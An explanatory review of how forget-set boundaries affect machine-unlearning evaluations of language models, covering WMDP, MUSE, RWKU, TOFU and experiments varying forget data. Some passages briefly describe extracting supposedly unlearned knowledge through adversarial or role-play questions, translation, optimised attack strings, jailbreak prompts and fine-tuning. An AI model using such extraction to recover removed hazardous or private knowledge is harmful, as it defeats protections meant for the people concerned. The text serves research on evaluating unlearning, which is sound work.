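# How the Choice of Forget Set Shapes Unlearning Evaluations in Language Models

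## What are forget, adjacent and retain sets, and what does an unlearning score report?

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing chosen material from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. A large language model learns by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts text well. These parameters don't correspond neatly to individual documents or facts, so an operator cannot delete one like a database entry. Training a new model without the unwanted material would serve some purposes, but it is usually too expensive for large models. Most unlearning methods instead train the finished model a little further.

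Since about 2016, technical experts and policymakers have looked to unlearning as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024). Researchers later applied it to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

An evaluation of an unlearning method has to check that the model has lost the target knowledge and kept the rest. Both checks depend on first deciding where the target ends. The *forget set* represents what the model must lose, and the *retain set* represents what it must keep. *Adjacent material* is close to the target in topic, wording or entity but falls outside the unlearning request. Some of it should be in the retain set, but careless evaluators never test it. *Under-forgetting* means that someone can still get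 the target out of the model afterwards, and *over-forgetting* means that the model has lost knowledge outside the request.

### Removing examples and removing knowledge

The word "unlearning" covers two aims. *Data-level unlearning* removes the influence of particular training examples, while *knowledge-level unlearning* removes the knowledge itself, whatever its source. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) describes the second aim as making specific facts non-extractable while the model keeps the rest.

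Achieving one aim does not guarantee the other. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer can remove every record containing a phone number and retrain, yet the new model may still produce the number because it has learned from other phone numbers what they look like. In their more worrying health example, a developer trains a model without one person's records but with those of many similar people. A user who supplies that person's address and demographic details may still get the model to infer her condition. Conversely, a method can stop a model from stating a fact while the original examples still influence its parameters, which would probably not satisfy a law that required removal of the data.

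The reason behind a request affects which aim fits it. Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, argue that a test for verbatim passages may be enough for copyright, which protects the exact form of words, whereas a model can breach someone's privacy in any phrasing. This overstates how well string matching can test for copyright infringement, at least in the United States, where courts apply a standard of "substantial similarity" case by case, as Bogen and colleagues describe. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, separates methods meant to remove a model's internal knowledge from those that control its behaviour and leave internal traces in place. Researchers disagree over which aim a test should serve.

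### Four things that go by the name "forget set"

If a novelist asked a company to remove her medical history from its language model, the company's engineers could mean any of four things by "the forget set".

They could mean the *unlearning request*, which is what she wants removed, stated in ordinary terms. Such a request is seldom a list of training examples. Search engines require something close to such a list. Google's erasure form, as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe it, requires the addresses of the offending pages and the search queries that lead to them. A language model has no page addresses to list. Even a request to remove a single item of text is vague, since the item might be a sentence or a whole document.

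They could mean the *forget data*, the texts or question-answer pairs on which they train the unlearning method. These might be some hospital letters or forty question-answer pairs about her diagnosis. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers usually handle a request about a person or other entity by building a collection of samples related to it. The samples need not come from the model's original training corpus, which outsiders rarely see. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes a common way around that obstacle, called learn-then-unlearn, in which researchers teach a model new facts and then try to remove them. In the usual two-stage version, which *ConceptGuard* (2026) sets out, they fine-tune the model on forget and retain data together and then apply the unlearning method. This way they know exactly what they put in,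 which nobody does for a model trained on the open web.

The *forget questions* test whether the targeted knowledge is gone. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this set of test queries the "forget set". They looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public repository and found that 82% used an evaluation built on forget and retain queries. Some benchmarks supply forget questions but no forget data, so the questions alone define the target.

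The last item is the knowledge that the model holds about the novelist, which nobody can list in full. It might include an illness from a newspaper profile that the company never collected, and lack an operation that the hospital letters record. *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls this gap between the collected data and the model's knowledge forget-set misalignment. The strength of the knowledge also varies. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports that facts that appear more often in pre-training data are harder to unlearn, so two lines of the same forget data can require very different amounts of work.

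Published definitions mix these meanings. *KUDA* (2026) calls one subset of the training data both "forgetting knowledge" and the "forgetting set", as though a text and what a model learns from it were the same thing. *LACUNA* (2026) defines the forget set as pairs of prompts and outputs, but requires the effect of unlearning to extend to unseen paraphrases, which are outside that set. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) avoids this mismatch by treating a whole class of sequences around each forget example as "in-scope".

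*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the extension explicit. Its "real" forget set contains only verbatim samples from the training corpus. Its "ideal" forget set adds everything with the same meaning, including paraphrases and logical entailments that may appear nowhere in the corpus. Entailments expand the set much further than paraphrases do. For example, a letter that records daily insulin injections strongly suggests a diagnosis of diabetes, and it is not obvious which inferences of this kind the set should include.

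### What the methods optimise

Most methods fine-tune the model to minimise a sum of two terms, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D_f for the forget data, D_r for the retain data, x for a prompt and y for the response to it. The unlearning loss ℓ_f typically falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the forget responses. The retention loss ℓ_r falls as the model predicts the retain data better, and λ sets its weight. Engineers without access to the retained training data have to find a substitute for D_r or drop the retention loss.

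This sum has no term for material outside both sets. If the company fills D_f with hospital letters and D_r with encyclopaedia articles on other subjects, any change in the model's knowledge of her novels is a side effect.

The simplest unlearning loss gives *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training by increasing the prediction error on the forget data. That error has no upper limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model quickly starts producing gibberish. *GradDiff*, short for gradient difference, adds the retention term to gradient ascent.

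Zhang and colleagues proposed *NPO* (negative preference optimization) to slow the collapse. It treats each forget response as a rejected answer and multiplies the gradient-ascent update by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. Here π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and original models give the response, and β is a setting. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the response becomes unlikely. *SimNPO*, from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for response length instead.

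*RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's internal representations of a text, whereas the methods above change the probability of an answer. *UNDIAL* (2024) introduced a method of the same name, which lowers the score of each unwanted token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's own predictions and then trains the model to reproduce the altered predictions.

### The retrained reference

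In data-level unlearning, a score on forget questions should fall to the level of a *retrained reference*, the standard comparison, which is a model trained from the start without the forget data D_f. If 𝒜 is the training procedure and D the full training data, the reference is 𝒜(D \ D_f), and unlearning succeeds to the extent that the altered model behaves like it. The strict version, exact unlearning, requires that unlearning and retraining produce the same distribution of models over the randomness of training. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) make clear in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that no test with a fixed list of questions can establish this.

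The reference model still answers questions and scores above zero. When Thaker and colleagues asked a retrained model about a fictitious author it had never seen, it gave a fluent but wrong description. Fan and colleagues report that a model trained on news articles scored 62.93 on knowledge of those articles, while the retrained model scored 33.32. Gradient ascent reduced this score to 0.00, but it also reduced the score on retained knowledge from 54.31 to 0.00.

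In a test on books, the retrained model scored 28.90 on the forgotten material and SimNPO scored 0.00. Whether the lower score is better depends on the aim of unlearning. Fan and colleagues mark lower as better, which suits a knowledge-level aim. By the data-level standard, SimNPO removed too much, since a model trained without the books would still have much of that knowledge. SimNPO also scored lower on the material it should have retained, 48.27 against 74.50 for the retrained model.

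Some scores directly measure how far the unlearned model is from the reference. A common example is "forget quality", the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's behaviour with the retrained model's. A high value means the test found little evidence of a difference.

Outsiders cannot build a retrained reference for a commercial model because they lack the training corpus, and the developer would have to do the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid. Researchers mostly use the reference in learn-then-unlearn experiments, where they can repeat a short round of fine-tuning with some of the facts left out.

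Even where a reference model exists, someone had to decide where the target ends by choosing what to leave out of the retraining. Bogen and colleagues describe this choice as involving "difficult, if not arbitrary, trade-offs". For example, a developer who removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman still has to decide whether to remove photographs of people in Halloween costumes. In the novelist's case, if the company leaves out only her hospital letters, an interview about her third novel that mentions her illness stays in the training data, and the reference model may well answer some of the medical questions. If the company leaves out every text that mentions her, the reference model can do little more than guess or infer the answers.

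### Two models, scored twice

Suppose the company tries two unlearning methods and tests the resulting models, A and B, on 100 questions. Ten are about the novelist's medical history, ten are about her novels and 80 are general. The original model answered all of them correctly. Model A correctly answers 1 medical question, 2 questions about the novels and 78 general ones. Model B correctly answers 1 medical question, 9 about the novels and 79 general ones.

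| Target | Model | Correct on forget questions | Correct on retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her medical history | A | 1 of 10 (10%) | 80 of 90 (88.9%) |
| Her medical history | B | 1 of 10 (10%) | 88 of 90 (97.8%) |
| Everything about her | A | 3 of 20 (15%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| Everything about her | B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 79 of 80 (98.8%) |

If only the medical facts are the target, the models tie on forgetting and B does better on retention. If everything about her is the target, A looks far better at forgetting, with a forget-set accuracy of 15% against B's 50%, and its retention is about one percentage point lower. The models and their answers are the same in both cases, but ten questions about novels have moved from the retain set to the forget set, so A's loss of eight of those answers now counts as successful forgetting instead of over-forgetting.

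The retain percentage also depends on how many unrelated questions are included with the adjacent ones. With the medical facts as the target, A has lost four-fifths of its answers about the novels but still scores 88.9% on retention. If the company had asked 800 general questions instead of 80, with the same success rate, A would score 96.5%. An evaluator who asked only the medical questions and the original 80 general ones would see both models score 10% on the forget questions, with retention at 97.5% for A and 98.8% for the other model, and could reasonably conclude that the two performed about equally well.

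## How wide is the forget set in the main benchmarks?

Five benchmarks are common in research on language-model unlearning. Their forget sets range from hazardous knowledge in whole fields of science to as few as forty question-answer pairs about two fictitious people.

### Whole fields

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system. They could not publish questions about the most dangerous knowledge, because the questions themselves would help attackers. The 4,157 multiple-choice questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) instead cover precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. For example, research on making existing viruses more dangerous stands in for the design of new ones. A model can therefore do well on the benchmark only by losing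 this adjacent material.

To check the proxy, Li and colleagues tested their models on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy was similar to that on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is modest support for the proxy, since both sets of questions came from the same writing process.

The biology forget data are the research papers that experts used to write the questions. For computer security, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "firewall bypass". They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive hacking content and kept those rated 9 or higher. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability. The unlearning method never trains on the questions, so a low score shows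 that forgetting extends beyond the exact training text. In biology it extends less far than it might seem, because the method trains on the papers used to write the questions.

Li and colleagues also collected retain data close to each target: general biology papers, and GitHub passages on subjects such as databases and operating systems. In their main experiments, they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. Their method worked better when the retain data differed clearly from the forget data, because training on similar text could teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. The version of the paper with 4,157 questions calls this method CUT, and later papers cite the work for the closely related RMU.

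Because the retain data was Wikitext, the training included few examples of harmless virology to preserve. Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. It lost only 1.5 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but on MMLU's virology questions it fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, no better than guessing. A model can therefore get a good WMDP score, by no longer picking the right answers to questions about hazardous biology, even if it has also lost closely related knowledge of ordinary biology.

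Li and colleagues built three smaller benchmarks out of MMLU subjects, each with a related subject to retain. Removing law lowered accuracy on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%, while removing physics lowered accuracy on mathematics only from 34.6% to 33.5%. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of related subject. Jurisprudence is arguably part of law, whereas mathematics is separate from physics, and the model's accuracy on mathematics was not far above chance before the removal.

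Li and colleagues released the unused biology and computing texts and encouraged others to train with them. Some work still uses Wikitext, though. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) pairs it with WMDP's original forget data.

### One series of novels, two boundaries

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the fictional world of Harry Potter. Their forget data contained 3.1 million tokens. According to *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), it combined J.K. Rowling's novels with discussions and blog posts about them. They tested forgetting with 300 prompts for the model to complete. Before unlearning, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and afterwards with "a talking cat and a dragon". They tested retention with standard benchmarks such as HellaSwag,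 which measures common-sense reasoning unrelated to the books.

Completions like these show that the model no longer makes the usual association in response to that prompt, but they are weaker evidence that it has lost the knowledge. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes a model that seemed to have unlearned Harry Potter but readily produced facts about him when the researchers asked in Russian.

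*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same Harry Potter novels but draws the boundary between forget and retain data differently. Its forget data are only the books, and the paper gives their size as 1.1 million tokens in most places and 3.3 million in one. Its retain data come from the Harry Potter fan wiki and include a page listing spells. A model that has forgotten the spells succeeds by Eldan and Russinovich's standard but loses points in *MUSE* for failing to retain them.

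MUSE's second forget set comes from BBC news articles published after August 2023. MUSE randomly splits these articles into a set to forget, a set to retain and a "hold-out" set never used for training. The retained articles resemble the forgotten ones in style and source but may not involve the same people or events. The books set is therefore a harder test of whether a method can keep closely related facts.

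### MUSE's measures and its reference score

Lee and colleagues score verbatim memory by giving the model the first *l* tokens of a forget passage *x* and comparing its continuation with the real one:

$$\text{VerbMem}(f, D_f) = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\,x_{[l+1:]}\big).$$

Here *f* is the model. ROUGE refers to ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps. The results run from 0 to 100. Knowledge memory is the average ROUGE score of the model's answers to questions about the forget passages. GPT-4 wrote these questions, and each correct answer had to appear word for word in the source passage. Utility is the same average for questions about the retain data.

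Privacy leakage concerns whether an outsider could tell that the forget data had been in the training set. A *membership inference attack* guesses this from how predictable the model finds a text. Lee and colleagues measure how well the attack separates forget passages from hold-out passages with a number called AUC. In their set-up, an AUC near 0 means that the forget passages look clearly familiar to the model. A value near 0.5 means that the attack cannot tell the two groups apart, and a value near 1 means that the forget passages look abnormally unfamiliar. They then compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference:

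$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

The retrained news model had an AUC of 0.47. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.94 would therefore score +100%, and one with an AUC of 0 would score −100%. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5% and 5%. Two further criteria measure how utility changes when the forget set grows to 3.3 million tokens and when four unlearning requests arrive one after another.

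The reference for the books is a model whose original training data did not contain the novels. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it only on the fan wiki. It scores 14.3 on verbatim memory and 28.9 on knowledge questions, and Xu and colleagues reuse these figures as their own reference in *From Domains to Instances*. A model that was not trained on the novels can still score above zero because the wiki retells much of what happens in them, and because ROUGE gives partial credit for shared words, some of which will appear in any English continuation.

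By the data-level standard, a method should aim for about 29 on the knowledge questions, not zero. The 95% confidence interval is 22.1 to 35.7, so the benchmark cannot distinguish a score of 25 from the reference. If the aim is knowledge-level, the score should be lower, but then the retain set should not include the fan wiki.

Gradient ascent collapsed on the books as it did on the news, scoring 0.0 on both memory and utility. Its privacy leakage was −25.0%, which MUSE classes as under-unlearning: the model could answer no questions about Harry Potter, but it still showed more signs of having been trained on the novels than it should have.

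Lee and colleagues write that an unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained model on any measure. But they also mark lower scores as better for both kinds of memory, and say that methods that score below the retrained model "perform exceptionally well". These two standards agree only while the unlearned model scores above the retrained one. In their 2024 tests, none of the eight methods satisfied every criterion.

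### One person

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) supply no forget data in *RWKU*. Each unlearning request is a famous person's name and a brief description. They argue that a developer could never find every text from which a model learned about such a person, and that feeding private text back into the model could leak it again. They suggest having the model write texts about the person and then running an unlearning method on those texts.

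Jin and colleagues took their 200 targets from a ranking of famous people by Wikipedia page views. GPT-4 wrote questions from the targets' pages. The team kept the ones that Meta's Llama 3 8B model could answer and checked them by hand, which left 13,131 forget questions. Of these, 3,268 are sentences with a blank to fill and 2,879 are direct questions. The other 6,984 are adversarial questions, which use nine kinds of phrasing, such as role play or asking which person a fact describes, to draw out facts that a model appears to have lost. In the 2024 experiments, models that no longer answered direct questions often still produced the facts when given the blanks and the adversarial questions, so a good score on direct questions alone is weak evidence of forgetting.

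RWKU also has a large neighbour set of 11,379 questions. Jin and colleagues started from the links on each person's Wikipedia page, filtered the linked subjects by popularity and asked GPT-4 which ones were related to the person without being wholly part of the target. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) lists only fill-in-the-blank and direct questions for this set, so an evaluator can compare the target with its neighbours on equal terms only on those two kinds of question.

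Jin and colleagues prefer people as targets because, in their view, a person gives the unlearning request a clear boundary. A name clearly identifies a person, but it doesn't determine which facts are about that person. One of their targets is Stephen King, and the fact that he wrote *The Shining* is also a fact about the novel, a separate subject with its own Wikipedia page. A question about who wrote the novel could therefore be classified as a test of either forgetting or retention. In RWKU, much of that classification depends on GPT-4 and on the links that Wikipedia editors choose.

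### Invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, doubt that famous people make sensible targets. They ask what it would mean for a model to forget a former president, and they expect most people who invoke the right to be forgotten to appear in only a few documents. To imitate such people, they had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, covering details such as birthplace, parents' professions and books. A first draft had many of the authors born in 1975 and used words like "whispers" and "tides" in book titles, so the researchers set these attributes in advance to add variety.

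TOFU follows the learn-then-unlearn pattern. Maini and colleagues first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs. The task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which amounts to 40, 200 or 400 pairs. The same pairs serve as both the forget data and the forget questions.

TOFU tests retention at three distances from the target: the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts about the world. The fictitious authors are the nearest set, but their biographies resemble the target's mainly in form, and there is little reason for the facts about one author to involve another. Doing well on this set therefore doesn't show that a model can keep facts connected to the forgotten person, such as those about a colleague or a home town.

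The main measure of forgetting starts from a *truth ratio*. For each question *q*, GPT-4 rewrote the correct answer in different words, giving ã, and wrote five similar but false answers, which form the set A. The truth ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where P is the probability that the model gives an answer, and the exponents correct for length. Suppose the true answer scores 0.2 after this correction and the false ones average 0.05. Then R is 0.25, and the model clearly prefers the truth. If both score 0.05, R is 1, and the model has no preference. The ratio can reveal knowledge that a model keeps but no longer states, and the rewording means that suppressing the exact training answer isn't enough.

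*Forget quality* compares the whole collection of truth ratios with the collection from a reference model fine-tuned only on the retained authors. The comparison is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(r) be the share of forget questions with a truth ratio of at most r. The test finds the largest gap between the two models,

$$D = \max_r\,\big|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r)-F_{\text{reference}}(r)\big|,$$

and forget quality is its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. A model that still prefers the true answers will have lower ratios than the reference. A model that has learned to avoid them may have higher ones. Either difference reduces forget quality.

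The p-value also depends on the number of questions. By the standard large-sample formula, a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 with 40 questions (2 authors) and about 0.0000002 with 400 (20 authors). The same gap from the reference would look like good forgetting on the smaller split and complete failure on the larger one, so results from different splits are not comparable. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 2-author split, which means that a test on 40 questions found almost no difference between the two models, not that 99% of the knowledge is gone.

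The same paper found that, on the larger splits, competing methods mostly produced nonsense, and their answers overlapped far less with the correct ones than the retrained model's answers did. As with MUSE, a score below the retrained model's was a sign of damage.

Maini and colleagues concluded in 2024 that none of their four baseline methods unlearned effectively. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) still calls their benchmark the "de facto testbed" for the field.

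### The designs side by side

| Benchmark | Unit of forgetting | Forget data | Forget questions | Retain data and general tests | Adjacent material tested | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in a field | Biology papers; GitHub passages on hacking | 4,157 multiple-choice questions, 412 of them on chemistry | Wikitext; MMLU; a conversation test | MMLU questions on biology, virology and computing | Accuracy |
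| Who's Harry Potter | A fictional world | Novels, discussions and blog posts (3.1 million tokens) | 300 prompts to complete | Standard tests such as HellaSwag | None | Familiarity with the books in completions and word probabilities |
| MUSE, books | The text and content of the novels | The novels (1.1 million tokens) | Passages to continue; questions from the text | Fan wiki | Fan wiki | Verbatim memory, knowledge memory, privacy leakage, utility |
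| MUSE, news | A set of articles | BBC articles (0.8 million tokens) | Passages to continue; questions from the text | Other BBC articles | Only other articles of the same kind | As for books |
| RWKU | A famous person | None | 13,131 blanks, direct questions and adversarial questions | No retain data; tests of reasoning, truthfulness, fluency and other abilities | 11,379 questions on linked subjects | ROUGE-L, membership inference |
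| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | 40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs | The same pairs | Pairs on the other invented authors; world facts | Other invented authors; real authors | Forget quality, model utility (a combined retention score) |

### Domains and instances

Xu and colleagues formalize this difference in width by distinguishing *domain-level* forgetting, which removes knowledge of a broad subject such as Harry Potter or biosecurity, from *instance-level* forgetting, which removes specific statements such as "Ron is 16 years old." They place TOFU at the instance level. RWKU, which targets people, fits neither level neatly, because a person is narrower than a field but comes with no list of statements to remove.

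For a domain, Xu and colleagues assume a function φ that assigns each text in the training corpus D to a subject. If q is the subject to forget, their "real" and "ideal" forget sets become:

$$D_f^{\text{real}}=\{x\in D\mid \phi(x)=q\},$$

$$D_f^{\text{ideal}}=D_f^{\text{real}}\cup\{x'\notin D\mid \exists x\in D_f^{\text{real}},\;x'\sim x\}.$$

The symbol ~ stands for equivalence in meaning. For an instance, the real set contains only training texts identical to the target statement, and the ideal set has the same definition as before.

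The definitions depend on φ and ~ but specify neither. A fan-wiki page about spells is about Harry Potter, so φ should place it in the forget set for that domain, but MUSE puts it in the retain set. Xu and colleagues use Harry Potter to test domain-level forgetting and measure utility on MUSE's retain set, so a method that removed the domain exactly as they define it would do very badly on their utility measure. φ also assigns each text to only one subject, which is awkward for a paper that explains how a virus escapes a vaccine and is useful to both vaccine designers and attackers.

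A different problem with the relation ~ is that it is supposed to cover logical entailments, but an entailment is usually not equivalent to the statement it follows from. "Ron is 16 years old" entails "Ron is a teenager", but not the reverse. If the ideal set includes every entailment, it also includes "Ron is older than ten" and "someone is 16", and no sensible request would cover the second. If it includes only equivalent statements, the model is still allowed to state that Ron is a teenager, which reveals most of the fact. Neither reading covers facts that reveal Ron's age only in combination, such as his year of birth and the year in which the story takes place, because the formula compares new texts with one forgotten text at a time.

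Read literally, the instance-level version also leaves out paraphrases that are already in the training corpus D. "Ron's age is 16" is outside the real set because it is not identical to the target statement, and the ideal set cannot add it because it is already in D. This is probably a slip in the notation, since the stated purpose is to cover reworded facts. It still matters because Xu and colleagues regard a reference model retrained without the real set as the best standard available in practice, and that model would still be trained on the paraphrase and learn Ron's age.

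In practice, software determines what goes into the ideal set. Xu and colleagues' tool, BiForget, uses fixed prompts to have the model that will undergo unlearning write the new versions. It stops when further samples add little variety, according to an automatic measure of similarity. On TOFU, it often stopped after one round because most of the rewordings were small changes such as synonyms. This procedure will find paraphrases but is unlikely to produce many entailments.

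A better similarity measure would not settle which entailments belong in the forget set. Whether a request to forget the novelist's diagnosis also covers a sentence about her insulin injections depends on what she wants kept private and what the law requires. She could say what she wants kept private, but researchers chose the targets in all five benchmarks, so there was no requester to ask.

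## How much do results change when only the forget data changes?

Researchers can measure how much the forget data matters by keeping the model, the unlearning method and the test fixed and changing only the texts the method trains on. Such experiments have produced seemingly conflicting results. In one, discarding 95% of the forget data made almost no difference. In another, different texts on the same subject produced anything from near-complete forgetting to none.

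### A twentieth of the data

WMDP comes with about 25,000 source articles, but the usual implementation of RMU trains on only the first 600. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether all 600 were necessary. They drew random subsets of 60, 30 and 6 articles (10%, 5% and 1%), ran the unlearning method on Zephyr-7B with each subset, and tested the resulting models on the ordinary WMDP questions. They repeated each random draw five times.

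With RMU and all 600 articles, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.7% to 30.5%. With 30 articles, it fell to 28.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between draws. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 57.5% with the full set and to 56.7% with 30 articles. NPO gave similar results, with biology accuracy falling to 25.9% with the full set and 27.5% with 30 articles. On computer security, the two RMU scores were within half a point of each other. Pal and colleagues call this similarity a *coreset effect*, after the term for a small part of a training set that gives about the same results as the whole set.

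They also tried picking articles by the size of the gradient each one produces, by its position within a cluster of similar articles, and by how well the model seems to have memorised it. None of these three methods was reliably better than picking at random.

The effect depends on going through the smaller subsets more times. A standard RMU run goes through the 600 articles once, whereas Pal and colleagues went through the 30 articles 20 times and the 6 articles 100 times, so the method processed 600 articles' worth of text in every case. The small subsets did not work with a single pass, and six articles needed more than 70 passes. The experiment therefore shows that, with the same amount of training, variety beyond about 30 articles adds little on this test.

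*RapidUn* (2025) reports an apparent counterexample on a different task, making a model stop responding to attack triggers. Every method improved as the number of forget examples grew from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, with the other settings unchanged. If those settings include the number of passes over the data, the smaller sets also received less training, which may explain the result.

#### Keywords

Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to keywords in the forget data. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words related to chemistry, biology and disease in each subset, deleted everything else and ran RMU on the remaining words for 300 passes. This produced most of the forgetting. A random 5% of the articles contained about 14% of the keywords in the full set, so a small sample covers a disproportionate share of the vocabulary.

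*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025), by an overlapping team, found a similar tolerance to changes within individual texts. The team hid random tokens in the WMDP articles, had the model rewrite the articles, or rewrote them with a model that embeds a statistical watermark. RMU and NPO scored about as well as with the originals, as long as no more than roughly 30% of the tokens were hidden. This fits the keyword explanation, because a faithful rewrite of a virology paper keeps most of its technical terms.

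If that explanation is right, it also casts doubt on what the method has removed. Pal and colleagues show the unlearned models continuing two ordinary medical passages, one about bacteria in urine cultures and one about viruses as carriers for vaccines, with strings of symbols and stray words. A model that breaks down whenever a prompt contains biomedical vocabulary will do badly on WMDP and on MMLU's virology questions but keep most of its MMLU average, the pattern Li and colleagues reported. Thirty articles may be enough because the method teaches the model to recognise a style of text, which is easier than removing the contents of 600 papers.

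Pal and colleagues also suspect that the articles are so strongly correlated that unlearning one also unlearns much of the next. They expect the effect would shrink considerably if the examples were independent. This limits the result to coarse forget sets. In TOFU's smallest split, 5% of the forget data is two question-answer pairs, and there is little reason to expect unlearning a writer's birthplace to also remove her father's profession. Pal and colleagues did not run TOFU because they consider its p-value too insensitive for fine comparisons.

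#### Where the small subsets fall short

The small-subset and full-set models are nearly interchangeable by some measures. When Pal and colleagues averaged the parameters of a small-subset model and a full-set model in various proportions, the WMDP score hardly changed, which suggests that training had reached similar solutions. An attack that adds an optimised string of text to each question also had similar effects, raising biology accuracy from 30.5% to 52.3% for the full-set model and from 28.0% to 48.7% for the 30-article model.

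The models did differ after further training. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned NPO models on up to 600 harmless examples, such as arithmetic problems, all of them recovered some of the hazardous knowledge, but in some settings the small-subset models recovered more of it, and faster. Two models with the same score after unlearning can therefore differ in how well the forgetting withstands further training.

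The results on MUSE are also more mixed than the claim of a consistent effect implies. On the Harry Potter books, RMU with 5% of the data gave a knowledge score of 19.4, against 18.7 with all of it, and kept more utility. On the news articles, the full set left the knowledge score at 54.7, while random 5% subsets gave an average of 13.0 with a standard deviation of 17.2, so the outcome depended heavily on which articles were drawn. With NPO and 10% of the news data, privacy leakage was −99.6%, almost unchanged from −98.7% before unlearning, whereas the full set had pushed it to +107.4%. Some of this gap may come from shorter training, since NPO made only five passes over the 10% subset, less text in total than one pass over the full set. But one would also expect a gap from data-level unlearning, because the other 90% of the articles were never in the forget data and nothing in the procedure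 would make the model treat them as unfamiliar.

### Five sources of forget data for one test

All of the subsets so far came from a single collection. Changing the source has a much larger effect.

Experts assembled the official WMDP texts by hand, which is slow to repeat for every new subject. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the experts with GPT-4o-mini. Given only a domain name such as "biosecurity", the model lists ten subfields. For each subfield, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary-school pupils to PhD students. It then turns each of the 800 bullet points into five short textbook chapters. Zhu and colleagues split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as forget data. They also built two simpler sets for comparison. For the *keyword* data, they asked GPT-4o-mini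 for key facts about the domain with no further structure. For the *filtered* data, they took passages that GPT-4o-mini judged relevant from two large public text collections.

Xu and colleagues object that text generated by an outside model reflects that model's knowledge, which may differ from the target model's, so BiForget uses the target model instead. For a given domain, the model first lists relevant concepts or characters. It then answers fixed prompts about each one, such as what its significance is in the field, at several levels of randomness. A second stage looks for knowledge that these direct questions miss. It collects 1,000 responses to jailbreak prompts, such as a scene in which a villain explains his plan. It also runs 1,000 prompts for question-answer pairs and keeps the pairs in which even the least likely tokens have a fairly high probability, which Xu and colleagues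 take as a sign of memorisation.

They then applied unlearning to Llama-3-8B with each kind of data and tested the resulting models on the same multiple-choice questions. The table shows their results with RMU. Dataset sizes are in chunks of 128 tokens, and random guessing would score 25% on either WMDP subject.

| Forget data | Biology chunks | WMDP biology (%) | Cybersecurity chunks | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
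|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 71.1 | – | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| Official | 24,453 | 28.4 | 1,000 | 26.3 | 59.1 |
| Textbook | 20,505 | 33.0 | 20,893 | 27.2 | 45.0 |
| Keyword | 20,000 | 70.4 | 20,000 | 38.2 | 62.1 |
| Filtered | 26,105 | 55.8 | 92,737 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
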